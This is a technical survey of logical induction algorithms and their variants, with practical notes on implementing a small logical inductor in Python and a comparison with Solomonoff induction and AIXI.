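Suppose every trader must write its strategy for day n in a number of steps proportional to n. If trader k has the clock k × n, the first ten traders can write at most 550 symbols in total on day 10, compared with about 11 billion under the clock n^k. Fewer symbols mean fewer sentences, which reduces the computation needed for most parts of LIA, but that computation is still exponential in the number of sentences, m.

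Restricting traders to linear time also weakens the lower bound on the market's running time. The trader used to prove that bound runs the market's program and then bets on the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 0.5". A linear-time trader can do this only if the market's prices can be computed in linear time. The trader must also reconstruct its earlier bets, but this takes little extra work if it bets only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on, because 2 + 4 + … + n is less than 2n. The argument therefore rules out linear-time markets but not, for example, a market that takes n² steps on day n.

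Some guarantees still hold if traders are limited to linear time. The traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that the limiting prices are coherent need only about log n steps on day n. Their trader for non-dogmatism takes about n³ log n steps, but a version that looks at the price only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on would also work and would run well within linear time.

A market limited to linear-time traders is slower to learn patterns. If the nth theorem in some sequence takes n² steps to write down, no linear-time trader can bet on it on day n. A linear-time trader can bet on it on day n², so the market may still learn the pattern, but much later.

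### Reading the same market on later days

In *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, Garrabrant shows that an ordinary logical inductor also withstands exponential-time traders if we wait longer between readings of its prices, using only those from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The nth of these days is 2^(2^n). An exponential-time trader may take up to c × 2^(n^c) steps on day n, for some constant c.

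We call the market with only these days the sparse market. Its list of proved sentences on day n is the original list for day 2^(2^n). If an exponential-time trader exploits the sparse market, we can build a second trader for the original market. On day 2^(2^n), the second trader runs the first one's program for day n and places the same orders, after changing every reference to day i into a reference to day 2^(2^i). It makes no trades on other days.

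The second trader is fast enough because n^c is smaller than 2^n from some day on, so 2^(n^c) is smaller than the day number 2^(2^n). This is how it works out for a trader that takes 2^(n²) steps:

| Day of the sparse market | Day of the original market | Steps the trader takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 34 million |
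| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 69 billion |

On each of these days, the second trader has the same holdings as the first and faces the same plausible worlds. Between these days, its holdings stay the same and plausible worlds can only be ruled out. Its gains are therefore unbounded and its losses bounded, so a polynomial-time trader exploits the original market. This contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor.

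The same proof works for other pairs of time limits. For traders limited to 2^(cn) steps, days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are enough, because 2^(cn) is the cth power of 2^n.

In this sense, waiting can replace building a stronger inductor, although skipping days saves no computation. On day 5, the sparse market uses every proof that has arrived by day 4.3 billion, whereas a version of LIA built directly for exponential-time traders could work from the list for day 5. The theorem therefore doesn't show that waiting is as good as a stronger inductor with the same proofs.

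The converse of the theorem is false. A market could have excellent prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, but price every sentence at 0 on all other days. Its sparse version might withstand exponential-time traders, but the full market's prices would not even converge.

### One market for every theory

LIA uses the list of proved sentences whenever it computes a price. The post *universal inductors* describes a market that uses no theorems and that we can adapt to any theory afterwards. A *universal inductor* is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of zeros and ones. Its basic sentences are "the first bit is a 1", "the second bit is a 1" and so on. Its prices must satisfy the logical induction criterion for a deductive process that never lists anything.

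To use this market for arithmetic, we assign a bit to each basic sentence of arithmetic. Every day, we condition that day's distribution on the sentences proved so far. Suppose the market gives probability 0.3 to A and B both being true, 0.2 to only A, 0.1 to only B and 0.4 to neither. The price of A is 0.5. If "A or B" has been proved, we drop the case where neither is true and divide the other probabilities by their sum, 0.6, which raises the price of A to about 0.83.

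According to the post, which gives no proofs, the resulting prices form a logical inductor for arithmetic, and conditioning the same market on the theorems of set theory gives another logical inductor. LIA's own prices can't be conditioned this way because they may be incoherent on any given day. If A is priced higher than "A or B", for example, the prices don't come from any probability distribution that we could condition.

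Coherence on every day requires more computation. Even if all truth assignments were equally likely, computing a formula's exact probability would require finding the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. This means counting solutions, the #P-hard problem that also makes logarithmic pricing difficult.

An open question in the post is how much the choice of universal inductor matters in the long run, and specifically whether the limiting probabilities of any two always stay within a constant factor of each other.

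### Other formats for orders

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest restricting traders to piecewise-linear formulas, which consist of straight segments. These formulas can add, take maxima and minima, and multiply by constants, but they can't multiply one price by another. The price-adjustment rule then has an exact rational fixed point, because on each segment its fixed points solve linear equations with rational coefficients. The formulas also can't become as steep, because repeated doubling over n lines produces a slope of only 2^n, far less than repeated squaring can produce.

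Budgeter would undo these savings. It multiplies the number of shares by the price to work out a possible loss, and it takes a reciprocal to scale the order. The combined formula is therefore not piecewise linear, even if every trader's own formula is. A piecewise-linear version of LIA would need a different Budgeter.

A yes-or-no check on whether a trader can afford its order makes orders jump as the price changes. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) uses such a check in its summary of LIA, canceling any order the trader can't afford, and describes its changes as harmless. But suppose a trader has 40 cents left and wants one share at any price. It can buy a full share at prices up to 0.40 and nothing above that. If a second trader sells half a share at any price, the two together buy half a share at prices up to 0.40 and sell half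 a share above that. They could gain at least 20 cents at every price, so from day 3 on, no price meets MarketMaker's tolerance.

Another suggestion is to let traders name a range of orders they would accept at a given price. For example, a trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.50, sell one share when it is above 0.50, and accept any order from buying one share to selling one when it is exactly 0.50. The market can then set a price of 0.50 and a trade of zero. Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's, guarantees that suitable prices exist for many such traders at once.

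This format again allows the abrupt traders that the continuity requirement excluded, but approximate prices no longer work. A trader that buys a full share at any price below 0.5 still does so at 0.4999. If a trader's jump is at the square root of one half, which is irrational, no rational price is exactly right.

In a third format, a trader sees no prices and can only ask for random truth values. A sentence with a price of 0.40 comes out true 40 percent of the time. Suppose a trader draws ten values for a sentence and buys a share if at most four of them are "true". It buys with a probability of 63 percent at a price of 0.40, 38 percent at 0.50 and 17 percent at 0.60. Its average order varies smoothly with the price even though each decision is abrupt, so the format needs no separate continuity requirement. However, the trader can only estimate the price, and it needs about 10,000 draws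 to tell 0.49 from 0.51 reliably. The guarantee is also weaker, because it is only that each trader fails to exploit the market with probability 1.

### Aiming at a single sentence

Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't tell LIA to concentrate on it. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem.

If traders could bet only on the conjecture, the criterion would require almost nothing of the market. A market could price the conjecture at 0.5 until a proof or refutation arrived, and at 1 or 0 from then on. Before then, both outcomes are plausible, so a trader's possible loss equals its possible gain. Afterwards, it can't gain anything. No trader would exploit this market, even though its price would never reflect evidence short of a proof or refutation.

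The market therefore has to price related sentences too. It could run the traders on the conjecture first, and then on other sentences in proportion to their influence on the conjecture's price. It would be hard to prove that this makes the price approach its limit faster. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest instead that a separate program decide what to compute, using a partly trained inductor to identify facts that are likely to be related.

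### Letting an oracle find the prices

Oracle induction, a variant by Alex Appel, replaces MarketMaker's search with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. The device takes a randomized program and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The consistent solution is that the oracle answers with a fair coin toss and the program outputs 1 half the time. A *bounded* reflective oracle covers only programs that finish within a fixed time.

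In oracle induction, the market on day t is a randomized program that prints a string of bits, and its prices are the probabilities of what it prints. With probability 2^-(t+3), it prints a completely random string. Otherwise, it draws a random trader and a budget, which is b dollars with probability 2^-b. The trader outputs a condition, such as "A or B", and the market prints a string drawn from its own distribution given that condition. The distribution is thus defined in terms of itself, and the oracle provides a consistent solution, as Brouwer's theorem does for LIA.

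Naming a condition is like spending 1 dollar on it. If A costs 40 cents, a trader that names A receives 2.50 dollars if A is true and nothing otherwise, as if it had bought 2.5 shares. The market's distribution is almost exactly the weighted average of the traders' distributions. In every world, the traders' average payout is therefore almost exactly the dollar each staked, and together they can gain very little.

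*Oracle Induction Proofs* adapts LIA's proof to show that no trader within the time limit exploits this market.

With the oracle, the remaining work is modest. Let f be the number of steps a trader may take on day t, and l the number of bits in the string. The oracle has to cover programs that take on the order of l³ + t³l² + lf + f log f steps. If l is 2t and f is t², this is on the order of t⁵.

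The oracle now does all the exponential work. To test whether a formula with n variables has a solution, the market queries the oracle on whether a random assignment satisfies it with probability above 2^-(n+1). A single solution is enough for a "yes", because it gives a probability of 2^-n. Budgeter's check of every plausible world also becomes a single query, about a program that picks a day and a world at random and checks for overspending. A real computer would have to answer these queries itself, so replacing the oracle with a program brings the exponential work back.

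Traders in oracle induction can't risk more than 1 dollar a day. Most of the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proofs respect this limit, but a few would need changes. Appel conjectures that suitable replacements exist. If they do, the market would have all the main properties of a logical inductor.

### Learning part of a pattern

A trader can profit from a single regularity without predicting everything else. *Forecasting using incomplete models* makes learning such regularities the goal of forecasting. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, so any weighted average of distributions in the set is also in the set. In one such model, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the remaining bits are unconstrained. In another, a noisy sensor has three possible readings, each of which always has a probability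 of at least 0.1.

The main theorem is that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that is true of the process. Several models can be true at once, and the process may react to the forecasts. As in LIA, the forecaster sets prices at which a combined gambler makes no profit. Each model has gamblers that would profit if the model were true and the forecasts kept violating it.

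The theorem shows that the forecaster exists but gives no algorithm or running time. The paper notes only that a forecaster always needs more computation than the models it learns from, which is also true of logical inductors.

For some incomplete models, there is now a bound on the errors. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies models that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is a 1. Her predictor mixes all hypotheses that programs with access to a reflective oracle can compute, with larger weights for simpler ones. Let d_t be the distance between its forecast for bit t and the permitted interval. If the limits are computable and the process respects them, then

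2 × (expected value of d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two limits and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. Whenever a forecast falls outside the interval, the copy uses the nearest permitted value. The copy is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, because a program with the oracle can compute it from the original forecasts. The mixture's forecasts can't do much worse than those of any hypothesis it contains, so they can need only a limited amount of correction.

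If K + C is 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. Like the limit on price swings in LIA, this bound restricts the number of errors but not when the last one occurs. The result also relies on an oracle that no program can compute, although some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, using a version of calibration that smooths the edges of each probability range. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error returns close to zero infinitely often, but they prove convergence only if the answers arrive regularly enough. Kusum's result doesn't need this condition because her predictor learns each bit before it forecasts the next.

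### Estimating answers in polynomial time

We can use a method that takes much less computation when a calculation of known length would settle the question. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on whether a licence plate number, 7614829, is prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. Because this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the probability rises to roughly 24 percent (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22). The number isn't prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099. Kosoy sets aside sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody can say in advance when a bet on one would be settled.

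Kosoy considers a yes-or-no problem together with a rule for drawing random instances of each size k. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a polynomial-time program P whose answers, read as probabilities, satisfy

average of (P − truth)² ≤ average of (Q − truth)² + ε(k)

for every other polynomial-time program Q, where ε(k) is a small error that may depend on Q. If the truth is a bit that no fast program can predict better than chance, always answering 1/2 is optimal.

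These estimates behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are calibrated. The estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to an estimate that one or the other happens, and the estimates for events that are independent in a suitable sense multiply to give an estimate that they all happen.

Kosoy proves two existence theorems. The first covers every problem, but the program receives a short hint for each size. This hint can be the code of the best short program, so the theorem proves that an estimator exists without showing how to find it.

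The second theorem gives an actual algorithm for problems where a fast program can generate random instances together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The algorithm tries all programs up to l bits long on l⁴ such instances, stops each run after a set time, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. With l = 10, it tries about 2,000 programs on 10,000 instances. If l grows only as fast as the logarithm of the problem size, the number of programs grows polynomially, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

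No logical inductor can be this fast, because a trader could run it and bet against it. That argument relies on questions about the market's own prices, so it doesn't apply to Kosoy's problems, whose answers don't depend on the estimator. Even so, a slightly slower program might always do better, so Kosoy's existence theorems use a notion of small error under which polynomially more time never makes a significant difference. The best achievable error can only fall as the time limit grows, and it can't fall below zero, so large improvements have to become rare.

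### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

The agent designed by Oesterheld and colleagues makes decisions instead of setting prices. In every round of the auction described earlier, it chooses an option and estimates the reward from that option. It needs only slightly more computing time than a single hypothesis does.

This agent meets a standard with two parts. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have a reason to reject any hypothesis that infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates. The agent must follow the hypothesis's advice in some rounds and add up the rewards minus the promises in those rounds. This total must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

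Suppose one option in round t pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, and the other pays a known amount x. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises x. That option always pays x, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the digit pays 0.50 on average when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.50. The agent also can't overestimate on average, so it has to earn what it estimates. To do that, it must take the digit in almost every round where x is below one half, and the known amount in almost every round where x is above one half.

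This standard also handles choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.50, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the standard chooses the first option in almost all rounds. More generally, if a fast program can identify an option with a guaranteed reward in every round, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guaranteed reward.

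When two such agents play a game repeatedly, their choices can settle close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee with a fixed move. They can therefore learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each agent considers only the current round's reward.

The agent doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, and it must receive a reward in every round, so it can't hold open bets on unproved conjectures. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger standard could also imply the coherence of a logical inductor. They also consider an agent that maximizes expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices. That approach fails because it is hard to judge what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They conjecture that it would work if the agent sometimes chose at random.

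### Bets that no finite check can settle

Logical inductors price some undecidable sentences strictly between 0 and 1, but nothing ever settles bets on them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that the prices depend on a chosen theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, and give no reason to trust it. The test for plausible worlds also doesn't account for the link between the claim that a particular number has a property and the claim that some number has it.

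If bets paid out according to a finite check that becomes more thorough each day, a bet on a false sentence could keep paying. For example, the sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false, but if we check only numbers up to t, it comes out true every time, because x = t works. A bet on it would therefore pay 1 dollar forever.

No cleverer scheme can work for all sentences. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payout converges to the truth for every sentence with four alternating quantifiers ("there is an x such that for all y there is a z such that …"). Shoenfield's limit lemma shows that two quantifiers are already enough to rule out such a payout. If one existed for sentences with two quantifiers, an oracle for the halting problem could decide all of them. The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable, applied to programs that use the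 oracle, shows that it can't.

Instead, they treat a bet as the right to play a game. The holder of a bet on "there is an x …" may choose finitely many numbers and exchange the bet for a bet that one of them works. For a bet on "for all x …", the opponent chooses finitely many numbers, and the holder then has a bet that the claim is true for all of them. When no quantifiers remain, a calculation settles the bet. In the example, if the holder chooses x = 100, the opponent chooses y = 101, and the holder loses.

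The price then measures how much traders would pay to take the bet, not how likely they think the sentence is to be true. Suppose we know that a large number has a factor between 2 and its square root, but nobody can find one. The sentence "there is such a factor" is certainly true, but the bet is worth little to a trader that can't name the factor. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires a way to find it.

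This market also avoids the steps of LIA that take the most computation. A trader's order for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never grows as the price rises, so the market can look for each price separately instead of searching an m-dimensional cube. Traders can't sell shares they don't own and must be able to pay for all their purchases in full, so the market doesn't have to check plausible worlds to limit their losses.

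The restrictions exclude some useful trades. In LIA, a trader can compare the prices of A and "A or B" and trade only if A costs more. Under the restrictions, its order for A can't depend on today's price of "A or B", so the trader has to use earlier prices, and the difference may have disappeared since.

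## Writing and running a small logical inductor

Most of these variants have not been implemented, but LIA has at least one public implementation, Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, a small package that Alex Flint wrote to accompany a guide for software engineers. Flint chose simplicity over speed, so the code follows the 2016 construction closely and is practical only for tiny examples.

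### The Python package

A user creates a logical inductor and calls its `update` function once for each day. Each call takes an observation, which is a sentence that the program treats as true from then on, and a trading algorithm, which supplies one trader's formulas. The function returns a list of sentences with their prices.

The user therefore takes the place of the deductive process. The observations needn't be about mathematics and can include sentences such as "The sky is blue", because the program uses only the way sentences are built from "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

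The function `compute_budget_factor` does the job of LIA's Budgeter subroutine, `combine_trading_algorithms` does that of TradingFirm, and `find_credences` does that of MarketMaker. The tolerances are the same as LIA's, starting at 1/2 on the first update.

The main difference from LIA is that the user supplies the traders, one per update, because going through all pairs of programs and polynomials, as LIA does, would make any test impractical. The prices are therefore protected only against the traders the user supplies. The theorems about logical inductors assume protection against every efficient trader, so they don't apply to a run with ten hand-written ones.

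### The published example

The package comes with an example that runs two updates and prints these prices:

| Sentence | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | 1 | 0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | 0 | 1 |
| If the sky is green, the world is round | not yet priced | 0 |

The first set of prices is incoherent because anyone could sell a share of "blue" for a dollar, get a share of "blue or green" for nothing, and gain at least a dollar whatever colour the sky is. The second set is coherent but odd, since it describes a world that has a green sky and isn't round.

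The loose early tolerance is enough to produce prices like the first set. Suppose the first trader wants one share of each of the two sentences at any price, and LIA weights its trades by 1/2. If both prices are 0, the trader could gain 2 dollars, or 1 dollar after weighting, which is above the tolerance of 50 cents. If the prices are 1 and 0, it could gain only 1 dollar, or 50 cents after weighting, so MarketMaker accepts them. A search that tries whole numbers first would stop at these prices.

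Neither set of prices violates the logical induction criterion, because a logical inductor may have any prices on its first two days. For the same reason, a finite run can show only that a program stayed within its tolerance, not that it is a logical inductor.

Someone who wants sensible prices early can start with a stricter tolerance, such as 2^-(n+10) on day n, but the search then needs a finer grid from the start. The proof still works because it requires only that the tolerances have a finite sum.

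### Three traders and two sentences

The smallest useful version has a claim A, its negation, and a few traders. Let p be the price of A and q the price of "not A". The weights below are LIA's weights, summed over all budgets.

| Trader | Weight | Daily order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complement trader | 1/2 | 1 − p − q shares of each sentence |
| 2. Optimist | 1/4 | 0.8 − p shares of A |
| 3. Proof follower | 1/8 | buys one share of each proved sentence and sells one share of its negation |

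As in LIA, trader k starts on day k. From day 2 until a proof arrives, the only fixed point is p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The two traders together determine a price for "not A", even though the optimist never trades it and the complement trader's strategy favors neither A nor "not A".

Suppose a proof of "not A" arrives on day 6, and the search finds exact fixed points. The price of "not A" jumps to 1, but the price of A falls only to 0.10. At that price the optimist still wants to buy 0.7 shares of A, or 0.175 after weighting. This purchase exactly balances the sales of the other two traders, who sell 0.05 and 0.125.

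The optimist now loses 7 cents a day. Its copy with a budget of 1 dollar has 2 cents left on day 20, when the price falls to about 0.05. From day 21 the copy no longer trades, and the price of A is 0.

If the proof follower is first on the list instead, with a weight of 1/2, the price of A falls to 0 on day 6. Traders that react to proofs should therefore be early on the list in a run of a few dozen days.

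A short, fixed list also allows other weights. Suppose three traders each have a weight of 1/3 and a single budget of 5 dollars. MarketMaker keeps their combined weighted gain below 1 dollar, so their unweighted gains add up to less than 3 dollars. Any two of them can lose at most 10 dollars in total, so the third can gain less than 13 dollars. For the third trader on LIA's list with the same budget, the earlier bound is 768 dollars. However, a single budget may be too small for a trader whose bets take a long time to settle.

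### Keeping track of budgets

LIA writes Budgeter's scaling factor into the trader's formula, which then contains a term for every plausible world. A small program can instead store how much money each copy has left in each plausible world and recalculate the factor for every list of prices that the search tries. This saves memory, but the program still has to go through every plausible world.

Rice's *Logical inductor construction* gives an example that makes a good first test for this part of the code. A trader has 10 dollars and would lose 30 dollars in one world and 50 in another. The scaling factor must be 10/50, which reduces the losses to 6 and 10 dollars. A program that used the average loss, or only the loss in the first world, would fail.

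Requiring full collateral removes the need to consider worlds. In *Market Logic I*, a theoretical sketch of a similar market, a trader that sells a share it doesn't own must set aside a whole dollar for it. Suppose Alice has 70 cents to spend on a claim and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, Alice buys one share and Bob sells one, using his 30 cents and the 70 he receives as the dollar of collateral. If buyers put up x dollars and sellers y, a price of x/(x + y) makes the number of shares bought equal the number sold. A search is therefore necessary only when these amounts depend on the prices.

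Under full collateral, a trader that buys both A and "not A" has its money tied up, although the pair is certain to pay a dollar. *Market Logic I* describes a remedy from an early draft of logical induction, in which traders could exchange such pairs for cash. If A costs 50 cents and "not A" costs 45, a trader can buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and immediately exchange them for 20. A program would need a similar rule for each of the other logical connectives.

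### Grid search, nudging and gradient descent

Any method may propose prices, as long as the program accepts only those that pass MarketMaker's test. A poor search method can then fail to find prices, but it can't make the market exploitable. The test uses the largest possible gain, M. If t is the combined order for a sentence and v is its price, the order can gain at most t × (1 − v) if it is a purchase, and |t| × v if it is a sale. M is the sum of these maximum gains over all sentences. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly at a fixed point.

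Grid search is the simplest method, and it succeeds if the grid is fine enough. With steps of 0.01, there are 10,201 combinations of prices to try for two sentences and about 10 billion for five.

Repeated halving is faster, but it requires that each order depend only on its own sentence's price. The complement trader's orders also depend on another sentence's price, so a market that includes this trader needs another method. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this dependence "cross-elasticity of demand", a term from economics.

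One option is to raise each price slightly when the combined trader buys and lower it slightly when the trader sells. Rice notes that steps of a fixed size can loop. Suppose a trader buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and the search starts at 0.3 with steps of 0.3. The price rises to 0.6, then alternates between 0.9 and 0.6 forever. The trader could gain 8 cents at 0.6 and 9 cents at 0.9, so neither price is acceptable from day 4, when the tolerance is 6.25 cents. Rice suggests shrinking the steps over time or making them proportional to the order. Adding the whole order to the price gives LIA's own adjustment rule, which loops for the complement trader. Adding half the order moves the prices from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 in one step, and that trader then stops trading.

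Gradient descent instead follows the slope of M downwards. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested using it to find approximately stable prices but didn't test it. Two small examples show that it can do better or worse than nudging.

Suppose a trader buys 0.5 − q shares of A and p − 0.5 shares of an unrelated sentence B, where q is now the price of B. The only fixed point has both prices at 0.5. Nudging the prices by a multiple of the order moves them at right angles to the line from them to that point, so they circle it without getting closer until they reach the edge of the square, however small the steps. But M is half of |p − 0.5| + |q − 0.5|, so gradient descent on M with shrinking steps leads to the fixed point.

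Gradient descent can fail when a trader buys 0.1 + |p − 0.3| shares of a single sentence at price p. The trader buys at every price, so nudging raises the price to 1, where the trader can't gain anything. Gradient descent from any price below 0.6 ends at 0.3 instead, because M is 0.07 there and rises on both sides. From day 4 on, a price of 0.3 fails the test.

A small program can try gradient descent from several starting points, then nudging, and finally a grid search, but the fixed-point problem is still hard in the worst case.

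### Checking a run

The most important check is to recompute M each day in separate code and compare it with the tolerance. The table shows this check for the three traders on day 6, after the proof of "not A". The tolerance is 1/64, or about 1.6 cents.

| Price of A | Price of "not A" | Largest possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 20 cents | rejected |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 7 cents | rejected |
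| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.5 cents | accepted |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | accepted |

Like MarketMaker's test, the check must include contradictory assignments. In the second row, the combined trader sells both sentences and gains most if both are false, even though they can't both be false. If the program checked only the plausible world, it would report 4.5 cents instead of 7.

Two more checks take little computation. The combined trader's total gain should never reach 1 dollar in any world, and no budgeted copy should ever have lost more than its budget in a plausible world. Exact fractions are safer than ordinary floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 digits, so their rounding errors exceed the tolerance by about day 50.

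### What can go wrong

A search may stall with M above the tolerance. If halving the grid spacing roughly halves the smallest M, the grid was too coarse. If the smallest M hardly changes, one trader's order probably jumps at some price, in which case no grid will help. It is easy to write such a trader in ordinary code, with a line such as "if the price is below 0.5, buy one share, otherwise sell one". Flint's package prevents this mistake by building all orders from LIA's continuous operations.

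Budgets can stop a good trader before its bets pay off. This happened to the copies of the "1 + 1 = 2" trader that ran out of money before the proof arrived. In such cases, the scaling factor drops to 0 but the trader's total without a budget later recovers, so the program should record the totals with and without the budget.

The search covers only sentences that some trader mentions. LIA prices all others at 0, so a sentence and its negation may both have a price of 0. A refuted sentence can have the same price, so a program should mark unmentioned sentences as unpriced.

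Contradictory observations cause another failure. If a user enters "the sky is blue" and later "the sky is not blue", no plausible worlds remain for Budgeter to check. The program should test for contradictions after every observation.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when no trader exploits the pattern of interest, because the code still passes every check. Suppose the sentences are "1 is divisible by 3", "2 is divisible by 3" and so on, and the traders use only the fact that a third of such sentences are true. The prices will all be about 1/3, and M will stay within the tolerance every day. To detect the problem, the user can run an extra trader on the recorded prices without letting it affect them. A trader that adds up the number's digits, buys a share if the sum is divisible by 3 and sells one otherwise would gain an average of 44 cents per sentence.

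The program should therefore test accuracy separately, by scoring the prices it gave before each proof arrived and comparing their error with that of a simple baseline. In this example, always answering 1/3 gives an average squared error of 0.22. A market has learned something only if it has a lower error than this baseline on sentences that its traders couldn't look up.

### Experiments and formal proofs

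As of late 2026, no published test appears to show that a program based on LIA makes useful predictions. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues outlined an experiment to test whether such a market would learn to respect logical patterns in practice. It would use a limited domain, traders that run in constant or linear time, and a standard approximation method for the prices. Flint's two-update example shows that the code runs, but it doesn't measure accuracy. *Simplified Logical Inductors* proposes a simpler design, but it is also untested, and its author didn't know whether it would work.

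Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof that LIA meets the criterion either. *Foundation*, a large library of mathematical logic for the proof checker Lean, includes both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and a section on provability logic, but its list of main results doesn't include logical induction. Much of a formal proof would instead need Brouwer's theorem, the bookkeeping of budgets over plausible worlds, and a precise model of polynomial-time programs. Gödel's methods would be useful later, for the theorems about sentences that refer to the market's own prices.

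## Comparison with Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend LIA for practical use. They suggest comparing it with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method for predicting observations, rather than with the fast approximate methods programmers use. In his slides, Andrew Critch, a co-author of the 2016 paper, also compares LIA with AIXI, an uncomputable method for choosing actions. Both methods are older than LIA, so their record helps show whether an algorithm that nobody can run is useful.

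### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, reads its program from a series of coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives each string x the probability that the computer's output begins with x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^-L over all programs whose output begins with x

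Given x, the method assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next digit being 1. For example, after ten alternating digits, a 20-bit program that alternates forever has 32,768 times the weight of a 35-bit program that alternates ten times and then prints only ones.

M is also a weighted average of predictors (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). Some of these predictors output probabilities instead of definite bits. Each predictor has a weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program.

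These weights allow general laws to gain support from evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) contrasts this with Laplace's rule, which first treats every possible share of black ravens as equally likely. After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 99 percent that the next ten are black, but only 0.1 percent that the next million are. It gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero, however many black ravens are observed. In Solomonoff's mixture, the program that prints ones forever has a positive weight from the start, so the probability of an endless run of ones can rise towards 1.

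Suppose a random process generates the data, and K is the length of the shortest program for its probabilities. Let d_t be the difference between M's probability for bit t and the true one. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives Solomonoff's bound:

expected value of (d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …) ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

M gives every string at least w times its true probability, where w = 2^-K is the weight of the true process. From this, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives a limit of ln(1/w), or K × ln 2, on the expected total error measured in logarithms. The expected total squared error is at most half of that. If K is 1,000, it is at most 347 over the whole infinite sequence, so the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is below 35,000.

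No program can compute M's predictions. If one could, a second program could use it to print, at each step, a bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M would then give the first t bits of the output a probability of at most 2^-t. But the second program has a fixed weight in M, say 2^-500, and M always gives the program's output at least that much probability, so the two bounds contradict each other after 501 bits. A similar argument showed that a logical inductor must be slower than its traders.

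However, M's predictions are limit-computable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-L when one of them prints x, so its estimate of M(x) never falls. A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a similar mixture to choose actions. At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. Its experts are programs that give the probabilities of observations and rewards for any series of actions. AIXI considers all possible sequences of actions and responses and picks the next action with the highest expected total reward. With two actions and four possible responses at each step, a ten-step plan covers 8^10 cases, or about 1.07 billion, and each case needs a probability from the uncomputable mixture.

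AIXI's guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff induction's. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this is false for some choices of weights. If the weights make it seem very likely that opening a certain door ends all future rewards, AIXI never opens the door, so it never finds out that the door is harmless. Extra exploration can solve the problem. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

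Solomonoff induction doesn't need to explore, because it receives the next bit regardless of its forecast. LIA doesn't need to explore either, because the deductive process lists its theorems regardless of LIA's prices.

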